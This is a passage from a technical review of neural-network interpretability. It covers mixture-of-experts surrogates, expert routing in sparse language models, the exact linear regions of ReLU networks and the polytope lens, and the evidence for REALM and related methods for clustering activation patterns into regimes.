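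It is unclear whether the classifier has these separate ways of recognizing a warbler. Ghosh and colleagues set the ten most important concepts to zero and found that accuracy fell by 53 percent, compared with 28 and 42 percent for two methods that use a single expert. But they changed the experts' inputs, not the classifier's activations, so the test shows what the surrogate relies on. The groups also partly reflect the order of the procedure. Each round tends to accept the images that are easiest to imitate, and the required share helps determine the boundaries between groups. The original classifier also misclassified the images left at the end unusually often.

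In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds using pictures in which the background usually indicated the type of bird. The classifier recognized 96 percent of waterbirds over water but only 67 percent over land, and the rules for a misclassified waterbird included the concept "forest". They then modified the network to remove background information and fitted new experts. The background concepts disappeared from the rules, and accuracy on waterbirds was between 89 and 91 percent on both backgrounds.

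This supports the claim that the rules had captured the network's use of backgrounds, although the method discards any concept it can't read accurately from the activations. The result provides little evidence about the groups, since a single expert could have contained the same rule about forests. Ghosh and colleagues caution that the concepts may not reflect causal effects.

### Groups set by the analyst or by competition

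It is possible to avoid training a router at all. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *XpertAI*, divide a network's behavior by the size of its output. If the output y is positive and the analyst chooses a width τ, the experts are

$$z_m=\min(\max(y-m\tau,0),\tau),\qquad m=0,1,2,\ldots$$

With τ = 20 and y = 50, the first three experts give 20, 20 and 10, which add up to the original output. The analyst can then apply an attribution method to one range, for example to ask why a prediction is above 40 rather than above 0.

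Letzgus and colleagues tried this on a network that estimates age from photographs, using ranges 38.5 years wide. For people whose predicted age was above 77, the attributions for the highest range showed a reversal around the mouth that standard attributions masked. The researchers tested the reversal by replacing people's mouths with younger ones, which often raised the predicted age. So an arbitrary division can reveal a real feature of a network's behavior.

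The divisions have no counterpart in the network, because every range is computed from the same output number. To use attribution methods that work backward through a network's layers, Letzgus and colleagues had to train a new output layer with a separate unit for each range.

*Functional partitioning through competitive learning* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2025) groups data points through competition between several small networks. Each network predicts every point, then trains for one round on the points it predicted better than the other networks did. This repeats until the assignments settle. During this process, the algorithm adds new networks trained on the worst-predicted points and drops networks whose removal would barely raise the overall error. Finally, a separate classifier learns the boundaries between the groups, so that it can assign new inputs whose correct outputs are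 unknown.

Giving each group its own network clearly beat a single network on 6 of 25 datasets. On measurements of how a porous material deforms under pressure, it reduced the squared error by 54 percent. The algorithm had separated an initial hook in the curve and put all the concave stretches in one group and all the convex stretches in another. Tacke and colleagues found this surprising, and suggest that one kind of curvature at a time is easier for a network to learn. If so, the groups depend on the competing models as well as on the data. For example, straight lines would have to divide up the parabola from the first section, but a single flexible network could fit all of it.

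The algorithm has so far been applied to data, but it could also be applied to a network's outputs. Its groups would then show which parts of the network's behavior are easy for a small model to learn together.

### Can training find a division that is known to exist?

All of these methods would be more convincing if joint training reliably found a good division when one was available. Krishnamurthy and Watkins tested whether it does, using small mixtures trained on classification. They mostly used a loss that compares the experts' blended output with the target. The experts then share a single error, so they can learn to correct one another instead of specializing.

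Two linear experts trained on points from six clusters in a plane divided the clusters cleanly in repeated runs. Under three other training methods, including one that penalizes each expert for its own error, the experts did not do so consistently.

On images, the experts no longer divided the data cleanly. A mixture of five experts trained on the ten MNIST digits classified well but used only three experts, and one of them handled most of the images. The next dataset combined six types of clothing from Fashion-MNIST with six digits. One expert handled both sandals and 4s, and another handled a different mix of clothing and digits.

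Krishnamurthy and Watkins next checked whether a cleaner division was possible. They trained each of five experts on one pair of digits, froze the experts, and trained a router to choose between them. The router learned the division easily. They then froze this router and trained new experts under it, and separately froze a router from ordinary joint training and trained new experts under that.

Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, report a test error on MNIST of 8 percent with the clean division and 12 percent with the one found by joint training. On the combined images, the errors were 10 and 15 percent, respectively. Joint training therefore settled on a worse solution than one that was available.

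That doesn't make the pairs of digits natural regimes. The researchers chose them by hand, and routers learned several different pairings equally well. A stricter test needs data with one correct division, which Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, created. In their simplest task, the target is

$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2,$$

where the label c specifies which pair of coefficients applies. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 such rules, and gave each mixture as many experts as there were rules.

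In one version, the router received only the label c, so it only had to match each label to its own expert to divide the rules perfectly. Training still left some experts underused while others covered several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. Every training step used new samples, so lack of data was not the cause. One likely reason is that the experts also received c, so a single expert could learn several rules, and moving some of them to other experts would have lowered the loss little. Mixtures with the correct division built in usually performed best, especially when there were many rules.

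A network could switch between rules and a jointly trained mixture surrogate could still miss the switch. Muddled regimes in the surrogate are therefore weak evidence that the network has no clean ones.

### Remedies that bring their own assumptions

Krishnamurthy and Watkins found that a balancing penalty evened out the use of experts but did not divide the inputs cleanly among them. Images of 7s, for instance, still went to two different experts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proposed two other remedies. The first, attentive gating, lets the router compare its own internal output with that of each expert before it assigns weights. This requires running every expert on every input, so they also trained an ordinary router to imitate the result. The second is a penalty that encourages the router to send similar images to the same expert and dissimilar ones to different experts, with similarity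 measured by the distance between pixel values.

On the full MNIST training set, the standard mixture had an error of 3.8 percent. The similarity penalty lowered this to 2.9 percent, and the best combination of remedies reached 2.8 percent. These gains are about the size of the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.7 to 0.9 points.

The results on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, show more clearly how a penalty shapes the groups. With 20 experts, the choice of expert can give at most about 4.3 bits of information about an image's class. It gave 0.97 bits in the standard mixture and 4.18 bits when the balancing penalty was added. The mixture with the penalty would appear to have experts neatly matched to classes, but its error was higher, at 48.3 percent against 46.0 percent.

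The number of groups also depended on the penalty. With 15 experts available for the ten digits, the mixture used all 15 under the balancing penalty and fewer under the similarity penalty.

### Real switches inside language models

Many large language models are mixtures. In each layer, a router picks a few experts for every token, and the rest stay inactive. These experts are blocks of the network rather than readable models, but the switching between them is a real mechanism inside the network. The question is whether it corresponds to regimes a person would recognize, such as medicine or French.

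There is some evidence that routing follows subject matter at a coarse level. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, compared web text with mathematical text in five models and found that passages from different sources tended to use different experts. They attribute this to how the router works. It multiplies a token's hidden state (its activations at that layer) by a matrix to get a score for each expert, so similar hidden states get similar scores, and text on different subjects tends to have different hidden states.

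The reverse does not hold, because two hidden states can differ greatly in directions that don't affect the matrix's output and still go to the same experts. Wang and colleagues observed many such pairs. What the hidden state represents also changes with depth. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the word "apple" went to largely the same experts in the first layer whether it appeared in everyday text or in code. The overlap shrank in later layers, so the choice of experts depended more on context.

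In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) looked for topics within individual experts. They used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each expert, they picked the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. They then had a language model describe each feature and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

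An expert's 20 features should fall into a single cluster if the expert covered one topic, and into about 16.6 clusters if the features were assigned at random. Experts averaged 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, another open model. They are more coherent than chance but far from covering a single topic each. The exact figures depend on the number of clusters, since a broad subject like medicine could reasonably span several of the 50.

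These mixed groups can still be described. Lasy and colleagues combined the features into a written explanation of each expert and asked a language model to predict from it when the expert would be active. For gpt-oss-20b, these explanations, which listed unrelated specialties, scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for explanations based on the tokens the expert usually receives.

Balancing penalties are one probable cause of the mixture. A batch of training text may cover only a few subjects, and a penalty for uneven use of experts then pushes tokens on the same subject toward different experts. In a language model, this penalty shapes the network itself, so the resulting groups are real even if they look strange, whereas in a surrogate it imposes groups on a network from outside.

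Wang and colleagues found that sparse models can use different experts for texts with identical subject matter. They ran three sparse models on solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems, and compared which experts processed each solution. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60 percent of their most-used experts, about the same as one model's solutions to different problems. Which model wrote a solution therefore mattered roughly as much as which problem it solved.

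They also removed experts from gpt-oss-20b. In the last layers, they kept only the 12 of 32 experts that were most active on a single handwritten paragraph. Doing this in the last two layers raised the prediction loss on prompts about four different subjects by less than 10 percent. If a surrogate had a regime for each subject, those regimes would have matched nothing in those layers while the model was reading.

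When the text included the model's answers as well as the prompts, however, removing the same experts did substantial damage. In the late layers, the model at first used nearly the same experts for a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, but the patterns diverged as it wrote its answer to the question. Wang and colleagues did not see a comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5-21B, a model without extended reasoning, and suspect that the effect in gpt-oss comes from the fixed format that begins its answers. The clearest boundary they found in gpt-oss's late layers was between reading a prompt and writing a response.

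## The exact linear regions of ReLU networks

The mixtures described so far get their groups from a router or a statistical fit, either of which can reflect the designer's assumptions. A ReLU network already divides its inputs into groups, each with its own linear rule. Anyone with the weights can compute the exact rule for any input without choosing a number of regimes, a form for the experts or a penalty.

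### One linear rule for each activation pattern

An activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off for a given input. In a network with two hidden layers, the first layer computes $W_1x+b_1$, where the matrix $W_1$ holds its weights and the vector $b_1$ its constants. The ReLUs then set the negative entries to zero. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix $D_1$, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off, does the same thing. The second layer repeats these steps with $W_2$, $b_2$ and $D_2$, and the output layer applies $W_3$ and $b_3$ without a ReLU. Substituting each layer into the next gives

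$$f(x)=W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1\,x+W_3D_2W_2D_1b_1+W_3D_2b_2+b_3.$$

The network is nonlinear only because $D_1$ and $D_2$ depend on x. Both matrices are constant across inputs that share an activation pattern, so for those inputs the network computes an affine map, which is a fixed matrix times x plus a fixed vector. In a classifier, this applies to the raw scores but not to the probabilities computed from them.

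Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) used this fact in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* to build OpenBox, a method that replaces a network with a set of linear classifiers, one per region. They want explanations to be exactly equivalent to the network and consistent, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) distinguishes activation regions from linear regions, which researchers often confuse. An activation region is the set of all inputs with the same activation pattern. It is always convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear region is a connected set of inputs across which the network's slope is constant, and it can contain several activation regions. For instance, ReLU(2x) − ReLU(−2x) has two activation regions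 but only one linear region, because its slope is 2 on both sides of zero. Activation regions can also merge into one linear region when a whole layer is off. Hanin and Rolnick prove that for typical weights most activation regions have different slopes, so the two counts are usually close. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) points out that researchers use several non-equivalent definitions of a linear region, so counts from different papers may not be comparable.

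Activation regions are convex, so a single region can't cover two separate intervals with a different rule in between, although a component of DMM-MEN can. Even if a network handles both intervals in the same way, they will fall in different activation regions.

### Three units that make seven regions

Consider a network with two inputs and three hidden units,

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\qquad b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),\qquad c=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),$$

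whose output is a + b − 2c. For inputs of 0 and 1 it computes XOR. Three units have eight on/off combinations, but c can't be on alone, because two negative numbers never add up to more than 1. The other seven all occur, and each has a different affine map.

| Pattern (a, b, c) | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | both negative | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | only $x_1$ positive, sum below 1 | $x_1$ |
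| 0, 1, 0 | only $x_2$ positive, sum below 1 | $x_2$ |
| 1, 1, 0 | both positive, sum below 1 | $x_1+x_2$ |
| 1, 0, 1 | only $x_1$ positive, sum above 1 | $2-x_1-2x_2$ |
| 0, 1, 1 | only $x_2$ positive, sum above 1 | $2-2x_1-x_2$ |
| 1, 1, 1 | both positive, sum above 1 | $2-x_1-x_2$ |

These seven rules describe the network's behavior perfectly, but no part of the network belongs to just one of them. Unit c is on in three regions, and units a and b are on in four each. Ablating c changes the output in three different regions: from 1 to 2 at (2, −0.5), from 1 to 2 at (−0.5, 2), and from 0 to 2 at (1, 1). No ablation disrupts one region alone. Each region corresponds to a combination of units being on or off, so it need not be a separate mechanism. Dividing the inputs by whether c is on or off does pass the intervention test here, and so do the corresponding divisions for a and b.

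The boundaries between regions are more informative about the network's parts than the regions are. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that the linear functions of two adjacent regions differ by a single unit's term. In the example, turning on c adds −2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), no matter where the input crosses c's boundary. In a deeper network, the size of the added term also depends on which later units are on. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) writes the whole output as a sum of terms, one for each path through the hidden units. A term is nonzero only when every unit on its path is on. For the example, this gives three terms (a, b and −2c) instead of seven rules, and is equally exact.

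Exact rules can also change abruptly between similar inputs. The network outputs 0.99 at both (0.5, 0.49) and (0.5, 0.51), but the output rises with $x_1$ at the first point and falls at the second. Both rules are correct, but either one alone gives a poor idea of how the network treats such inputs.

### How many regions a network has

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit contributes one flat boundary. Hanin and Rolnick give the standard count for m boundaries in general position and n inputs, which is

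$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m}{i}.$$

For m = 3 and n = 2 this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, as in the example.

Adding layers can make the number of regions far larger. A layer can fold its input so that several stretches map to the same values, and the next layer then cuts all of those stretches at once. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) restates a 2014 result that Montúfar and colleagues obtained from such a construction. With L layers including the output, n units per layer, $n_0$ inputs and $p=\lfloor n/n_0\rfloor$, some choice of weights gives at least $p^{n_0(L-1)}$ regions. For two inputs and four hidden layers of eight units, this lower bound is $4^8$, or 65,536.

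Typical networks have far fewer regions than this. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the weights and biases, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume has an upper bound that does not depend on depth. Their rule of thumb for the total is $N^{n_0}/n_0!$, where N is the number of hidden units. For the 32 units in the example above, this gives about 512. To get many more regions, a typical unit would have to turn on and off repeatedly as the input moves across the space, which requires unusually large or well-coordinated weights.

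Training doesn't seem to produce such weights. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST and counted regions in flat two-dimensional slices through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, dipped slightly and recovered, but never grew exponentially. It also stayed close to its initial value when they trained networks to memorize random data.

However, "few" here means few for a given number of inputs. When a network has at least as many inputs as hidden units, Hanin and Rolnick's limit is $2^N$, and a single hidden layer with boundaries in general position reaches it. With 784 pixels as inputs, one layer of 60 units has about 10¹⁸ regions, far more than the 60,000 training images in MNIST. Stargalla and colleagues also prove that counting regions exactly is NP-hard even for one hidden layer, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. In practice, researchers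 usually count only the regions that their data occupy.

### Inputs alone in their regions

A regime should cover many inputs, but many linear regions in trained networks cover only a few. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) extracted the exact linear models of several trained networks. They counted the regions that held a single training example or, for classifiers, examples of only one class.

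| Data | Hidden units | Training examples | Occupied regions | Single-example or single-class regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two concentric circles | 160 | 1,600 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | 40 | about 400 | 155 | 52.9% |
| FICO credit data | 160 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 98.2% |
| Home loans | 10 | about 6,600 | 62 | 23% |

The figures for the classifiers mix the two kinds of region, but most of the credit examples must be alone in their regions. About 7,900 examples occupy 7,423 regions, so at least 6,900 or so have a region to themselves. Sudjianto and colleagues also found that one logistic regression predicts these data about as well as the network, so the thousands of regions can't reflect thousands of useful ways of judging credit.

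Since most regions are empty or nearly so, it makes sense to compute only the ones that are needed. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, do this with a method called Re3. It runs the network once on an input, records which units are on, and multiplies out the matrices to get the affine map for that input. The map is exact, and unlike OpenBox, Re3 does not need to list every region. Re3 also gives the same result every time, whereas the feature rankings that LIME produced for a set of spam emails with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.094. This stability is less impressive than it would be in a fitted surrogate, because Re3 involves no randomness.

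Barua and colleagues found the same fragmentation as Sudjianto and colleagues. On a health survey, the number of occupied regions rose from 14 with one hidden layer to 30 with two and 1,456 with three. The largest region held 67 percent of the test examples with one hidden layer and 5 percent with three. Barua and colleagues attribute the increase in regions to depth, but the networks also grew from 8 to 12 to 28 hidden units, so part of it may come from the extra units. On MNIST, networks that read raw pixels had between 9,921 and 9,996 occupied regions, almost one per image. New inputs also often land in new regions. With three layers, 235 of the 507 regions occupied by test emails contained no training emails, so a list of regimes based on the training data would have omitted them.

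Re3 can also show how far an exact rule extends. For each test example, Barua and colleagues calculated the distance to the nearest point at which a unit would switch. In their three-layer network for classifying iris flowers, the median distance was 0.109, on features scaled to a standard deviation of one. This figure is only a rough guide, because for later layers the formula measures distance in the previous layer's activations instead of the original inputs.

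They conclude from the differing feature importances that networks work like groups of specialized classifiers instead of following one global strategy. This doesn't follow, because the three-unit network's feature importances also differ from region to region, even though it only reuses the same three hidden units in different combinations.

Some small networks have activation regions that look like separate mechanisms. In *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, Picchiotti and Gori (2021) trained a network with six hidden units to compute "(v₁ and v₃) or (v₂ and not v₃)" from ten true-or-false features, seven of which were noise. A penalty on activity encouraged units to stay off. The network classified every input correctly, and the 100,000 inputs fell into three activation regions. In one region, every unit was off and the answer was "false". The other two regions corresponded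 to the two halves of the formula, and a different first-layer unit was on in each.

Picchiotti and Gori do not report an ablation, but we can work out from this description what one would do. For inputs in the "v₁ and v₃" region, disabling that region's first-layer unit would turn off the whole first layer, as in the region that gives "false". The network would then get those inputs wrong but still answer correctly for "v₂ and not v₃". These two regions would therefore pass the intervention test.

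The match depended on the penalty used in training. Without it, the network still solved the task, but its inputs fell into eight regions, one for each combination of v₁, v₂ and v₃. Picchiotti and Gori list the potentially high number of clusters as a limitation of their approach.

### The polytope lens

If single regions are too small to be regimes, groups of neighboring regions may be a better candidate. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) propose that the basic unit of meaning in a network is a group of nearby regions with similar affine maps. A polytope is a flat-sided shape, such as an activation region. Two regions that share a boundary differ in the state of only one unit, so nearby regions usually transform their inputs in similar ways. Black and colleagues tested three predictions on the image classifier InceptionV1 and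 on GPT-2 Small.

They first predicted that groups of regions would each have a single meaning. They recorded the on/off states of GPT-2's units on many tokens and clustered the patterns, measuring the distance between two patterns by the number of units whose states differed. They used HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters without needing a preset number of them. Some clusters in early layers grouped related tokens, such as "http" and "https". Later layers had clusters of terms for groups of patients in medical trials, decimal points in numbers, and expressions for spans of time. When they clustered the activations themselves, most clusters in both networks had a single meaning. They did not compare these clusters with ones from an untrained network or from scrambled patterns.

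The evidence gave less support to a stricter version of the idea, that the regions are essential to meaning. If they were, a fixed direction in activation space should change meaning from one region to another. Black and colleagues used a standard factorization method to extract 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2 and compared them with the clusters. Most of the directions also had a single meaning, so at least some features seem to keep their meaning across regions.

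Their second prediction was that more boundaries lie between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class. For pairs of images, they counted the units in InceptionV1 whose states differed and divided by the distance between the two activations. This density was lower for images of the same class. The difference was highly significant and grew toward the output, but it was small, so many boundaries also separate images of the same class. In an untrained network, same-class pairs did not have a lower density, so the difference comes from training and not just from the similarity of the images.

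The third prediction was that scaling up an image's activations in one layer would change its classification where boundaries were dense. Black and colleagues multiplied the activations by a growing factor and watched the predicted class change, for example from cougar to cheetah. The densest boundaries were about halfway between the activation and zero. They appeared in every direction tested, including random ones, but not in an untrained network. As the activations grew, they crossed fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class often changed anyway. Black and colleagues consider this prediction only partly supported.

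The result is less surprising given that a single linear rule can produce a change of class, so a decision boundary need not be a boundary between linear regions. For example, if one class has a score of x and another has a score of 1 − x, the predicted class changes at x = 0.5 without any unit switching on or off.

### From meaningful clusters to mechanisms

Black and colleagues note that networks compute approximately smooth functions, so any method that groups sufficiently close activations should find clusters with a single meaning. Such clusters are weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because we would expect them whether or not the mechanisms are separate. For example, the ten character-counting features in Claude 3.5 Haiku had clear meanings but were stretches of one continuous curve. Clustering on/off patterns instead of activations doesn't solve the problem, because each pattern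 confines the activations to a small region and so retains much of the same information.

None of the clustering experiments intervened on the network. For the cluster about medical patients, a researcher could find the units whose states distinguish it from other clusters, force them into the opposite states, and check whether predictions get worse mainly inside the cluster.

ReLU networks also allow a more direct test, which is to apply one region's affine map to inputs from other regions. Sudjianto and colleagues did this to check how well each local model extrapolates. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5). In the home-loan network, the model from the largest region scored 0.79 in its own region and 0.83 on all the training data, close to the whole network's 0.85. The other 61 regions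 therefore add little to the network's ranking of borrowers, so presenting them as separate ways of assessing a loan would be misleading.

For the concentric circles, the largest region's model scored 0.74 in its own region and 0.50 overall, which is no better than guessing. Curvature alone can cause this failure to transfer, as with the lines fitted to the parabola, so the scores do not establish separate mechanisms. A straight line that follows one stretch of the curved boundary between the circles will fail elsewhere, even if a network computes the distance from the center in the same way at every angle.

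### Smooth activations and attention

Most language models don't use ReLU, so they have no exact linear regions. GPT-2, for example, uses a smooth function called GELU. ReLU multiplies its input z by 0 or 1, while GELU multiplies it by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. That factor is 0.02 at −2, 0.31 at −0.5, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.98 at 2. A GELU unit therefore behaves almost like an on/off switch when z is far from zero, but the factor changes gradually as z passes through zero.

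Black and colleagues describe an extension, due to Balestriero and Baraniuk, in which an input belongs to each region with some probability. The network's map at that input is the probability-weighted average of the regions' affine maps. This has the same form as a mixture surrogate whose router gives several experts some weight. Getting distinct groups from it requires choosing a cutoff, so the division no longer comes from the network alone. The patterns that Black and colleagues clustered in GPT-2 already depend on such a cutoff. The cutoff may not lose much information, judging by Balogh's results on the on/off states of GPT-2 neurons.

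Attention also prevents a transformer from having exact linear regions, even if its feed-forward blocks use ReLU. An attention head multiplies activations from other positions in the text by weights that depend on the activations. The head would be linear if those weights were constant, but they vary smoothly with the text. Black and colleagues leave open how to extend their approach to attention.

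Researchers can still analyze one ReLU block at a time, as a function of its input activations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) does this for a small two-layer transformer. Over 220,738 samples, the first block had 67,313 different activation patterns and the second had 145,834, or about 3.3 and 1.5 samples per pattern. Even a single block is therefore severely fragmented, and each exact rule covers only that block's step in the computation.

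## Regimes built by clustering a network's activation patterns

Linear regions come directly from a network's weights, but most of them are too small to serve as regimes. REALM groups similar activation patterns and fits one linear model to each group. Cheng and colleagues argue that these groups reflect the internal structure of a trained network.

### From a deep network to K linear models

REALM does not cluster the patterns of the original network. Its first stage is distillation, which means training a second network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the first, the teacher. The student has one wide hidden layer, with 256 ReLU units for tables of data and 512 for images. For regression, training minimizes the average of

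$$\alpha\,(f_S(x)-f_T(x))^2+(1-\alpha)\,(f_S(x)-y)^2,$$

where $f_S$ is the student's output, $f_T$ is the teacher's, $y$ is the true value and α is 0.7. For classification, similar terms compare the student's class probabilities with the teacher's and with the true class.

Cheng and colleagues justify this detour by arguing that deep networks can have too many activation regions and that distances between long patterns are unreliable. The second reason is weak for their tabular data. The teacher there has hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, so its patterns have 320 entries, compared with the student's 256.

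The second stage freezes the student and records its activation pattern $s(x)$ for each input. Each regime has a center $\mu_k$ with one number per unit, and the distance from an input to that center is

$$D_k(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[1+(\omega-1)s_j(x)\bigr]\bigl(s_j(x)-\mu_{k,j}\bigr)^2.$$

Here n is the number of hidden units, and ω gives extra weight to mismatches on units that are on. Cheng and colleagues set ω to 10 for one dataset and 2 for the others. The router turns the distances into weights:

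$$\pi_k(x)=\frac{e^{-\beta D_k(x)}}{\sum_i e^{-\beta D_i(x)}}.$$

Suppose a student has four units, an input has the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) and ω is 2. The pattern's distance is 0.0275 from a center at (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0) and 0.45 from one at (0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1). With β = 1, the nearer regime gets 60 percent of the weight, and with β = 10 it gets 98.6 percent. Training moves the centers to reduce the average weighted distance while β rises from 1 toward a limit between 100 and 300. Most inputs in the tabular data and MNIST each end up with almost all their weight on one regime.

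The third stage keeps these weights fixed and fits a linear expert with a lasso penalty for each regime. For images, the experts take features from a convolutional layer in the student as input instead of raw pixels. The experts learn to predict the true labels rather than the teacher's outputs. The teacher labels only the artificial examples that REALM adds to tabular regimes with too few real ones. REALM is therefore closer to a readable replacement for the teacher than to a description of it, and Cheng and colleagues measure its accuracy rather than its fidelity to the teacher.

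REALM also trains a separate linear classifier, the explanatory gate, to predict an input's regime from its features. The gate's coefficients show which features favor one regime over another. In the main version of REALM, the gate explains the regime assignments but does not make them.

### Clustering values instead of patterns

Two earlier methods, MLM and SEE-Net, also build regimes from hidden layers, but they cluster the continuous activations. Two inputs with the same on/off pattern can therefore end up in different regimes.

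Seo, Lin and Li (2021), in *Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks*, introduced MLM, which clusters the activations of each layer separately. Inputs that fall in the same sequence of clusters form a cell. On a dataset of California house prices, three layers with six clusters each allowed 216 sequences, of which 64 occurred. MLM fits a linear model to each cell, using the real examples and artificial ones labeled by the network. It then merges cells whose linear models make similar predictions into a number of groups chosen by the user, which was 30 for the house prices.

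Merging by prediction and clustering by activation pattern can produce different regimes. In the two-unit network from the first section, which computes ReLU(2x) − ReLU(−2x), positive inputs have the pattern (1, 0) and negative inputs have (0, 1). Clustering these patterns with K = 2 would recover the division that ablation confirmed, whereas MLM would tend to merge the two sides because the slope is 2 on both.

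Similar patterns can also correspond to very different rules, because patterns do not record how much each unit affects the output. In the three-unit network from the previous section, turning on unit c can change the rule from $x_1+x_2$ to $2-x_1-x_2$. This reverses both slopes but changes only one entry of the pattern. REALM could easily put both rules in one regime, while MLM's merging step would tend to keep them apart.

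MLM assigns new inputs to groups by their original features, because Seo and colleagues want the assignment to be readable too. They say the method produces a stand-alone model and does not explain a network in operation, but they do measure how closely MLM's predictions match the network's. On a bicycle-rental dataset, the gap shrank as they allowed more cells. The same would happen with the parabola, so this trend does not show that the cells are real.

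Seo and Li, in *Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net* (2024), replaced the separate clustering step with a trainable one. A "guidance" network produces soft clusters at each layer, and trainable gates merge combinations of these clusters into a few classes, each with a linear model. The whole system is trained to predict the labels. In a second stage, a linear router learns to imitate the guidance network's classes while the linear models are retrained.

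SEE-Net's classes come from the hidden layers of a network trained to form useful classes, so they do not describe a network that existed beforehand. As with the jointly trained mixtures, the division into classes depends on the loss and the number of classes allowed.

### Five regimes in a synthetic surface

Cheng and colleagues tested whether REALM could recover regimes that they had built into artificial data. They drew 2,000 points from a square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. With $r=\max(|x_1|,|x_2|)$, the target was

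$$y=\begin{cases}0.5+0.5x_1-0.5x_2 & \text{if } r\le 0.5,\\ r-0.5 & \text{if } r>0.5,\end{cases}$$

plus a little noise. The surface has a flat, tilted center and four sloping sides, one for each direction in which r can increase, so it has five linear regimes.

REALM, MLM and SEE-Net were all run with K set to 5. On a plot of the assignments, MLM missed almost all of the center and the right side, and SEE-Net's groups cut across the true boundaries. REALM's groups followed the boundaries most closely. This is encouraging evidence that clustering a student network's activation patterns can find linear pieces in data, although it comes from one surface and REALM did not have to find the number of pieces.

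The true regimes in this test are defined by the data, and nobody checked how the teacher computes the surface. The four sides share the formula r − 0.5, so a network could calculate r once and use it for all of them. The surface also jumps at some edges of the center, but a ReLU network is continuous and can only change steeply there. A test of mechanism recovery would need a teacher with a known internal switch, such as the gate from the first section that either copies a value or outputs nothing.

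### Accuracy on six datasets

The comparison covered three image datasets and three tabular datasets, which record hourly bicycle rentals, California house prices and types of forest cover. The score is root-mean-square error (lower is better) for bicycle rentals and house prices, and AUC (higher is better) for forest cover.

| Data | Regimes | Plain linear model | REALM | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
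| Bike Sharing (error) | 50 | 203.5 | 142.3 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| California Housing (error) | 150 | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.525 | 0.515 |
| Covertype (AUC) | 30 | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

REALM closes 45 to 70 percent of the gap between a plain linear model and the teacher. Almost all the remaining loss arises after distillation. On Bike Sharing, the student's error is only 0.9 above the teacher's, but REALM's is 51.9 above the student's.

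This matters for the claim that the regimes summarize the student. Cheng and colleagues say that the student is approximately linear within each regime and cite REALM's performance as support. But on the Bike Sharing dataset, replacing the student with 50 linear experts raises the error by 57 percent, so either much of what the student computes there varies within regimes or the experts fit it badly.

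REALM beat MLM and the final version of SEE-Net wherever Cheng and colleagues compared them, but the comparison with MLM is unreliable. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that MLM was unstable in their setup, where its two versions had average errors of 875 and 823 on Bike Sharing, about four times that of a plain linear model. Seo and colleagues had reported 60.9 and 66.7. The two sets of errors are not directly comparable, because the teams prepared the data differently and their networks had different errors (89.5 for Cheng's team, 47.6 for Seo's). Still, the MLM errors that Seo's team reported were 28 and 40 percent above its network's error, while REALM's error was 59 percent above its own network's.

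The comparison is closer on the California data, because the two networks had almost equal errors, 0.515 and 0.517. Seo and colleagues reported an error of 0.584 for MLM with 30 groups, lower than REALM's 0.608 with 150. This makes REALM's lead less certain, but it does not settle which method is better, because the data splits and one feature differed. Seo and Li tested SEE-Net on other tables, so its results here cannot be compared with original figures.

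On the images, REALM nearly matched its teacher on MNIST and beat SEE-Net on all three datasets. The regimes are easy to recognize. Handwritten 1s fall into separate regimes for formal, slanted and thin upright strokes. One regime of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, combines mostly white dogs on blue backgrounds with bluish trucks. But the images in each of these regimes have similar pixels, so a method that used no information from inside a network might group them the same way.

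### What each ablation establishes

A powerful router can do most of the predicting itself, so Cheng and colleagues tested whether REALM's router does. They replaced each linear expert with a constant, either the average target in its regime or the class frequencies. Performance fell on all six datasets and varied more between runs on four of them.

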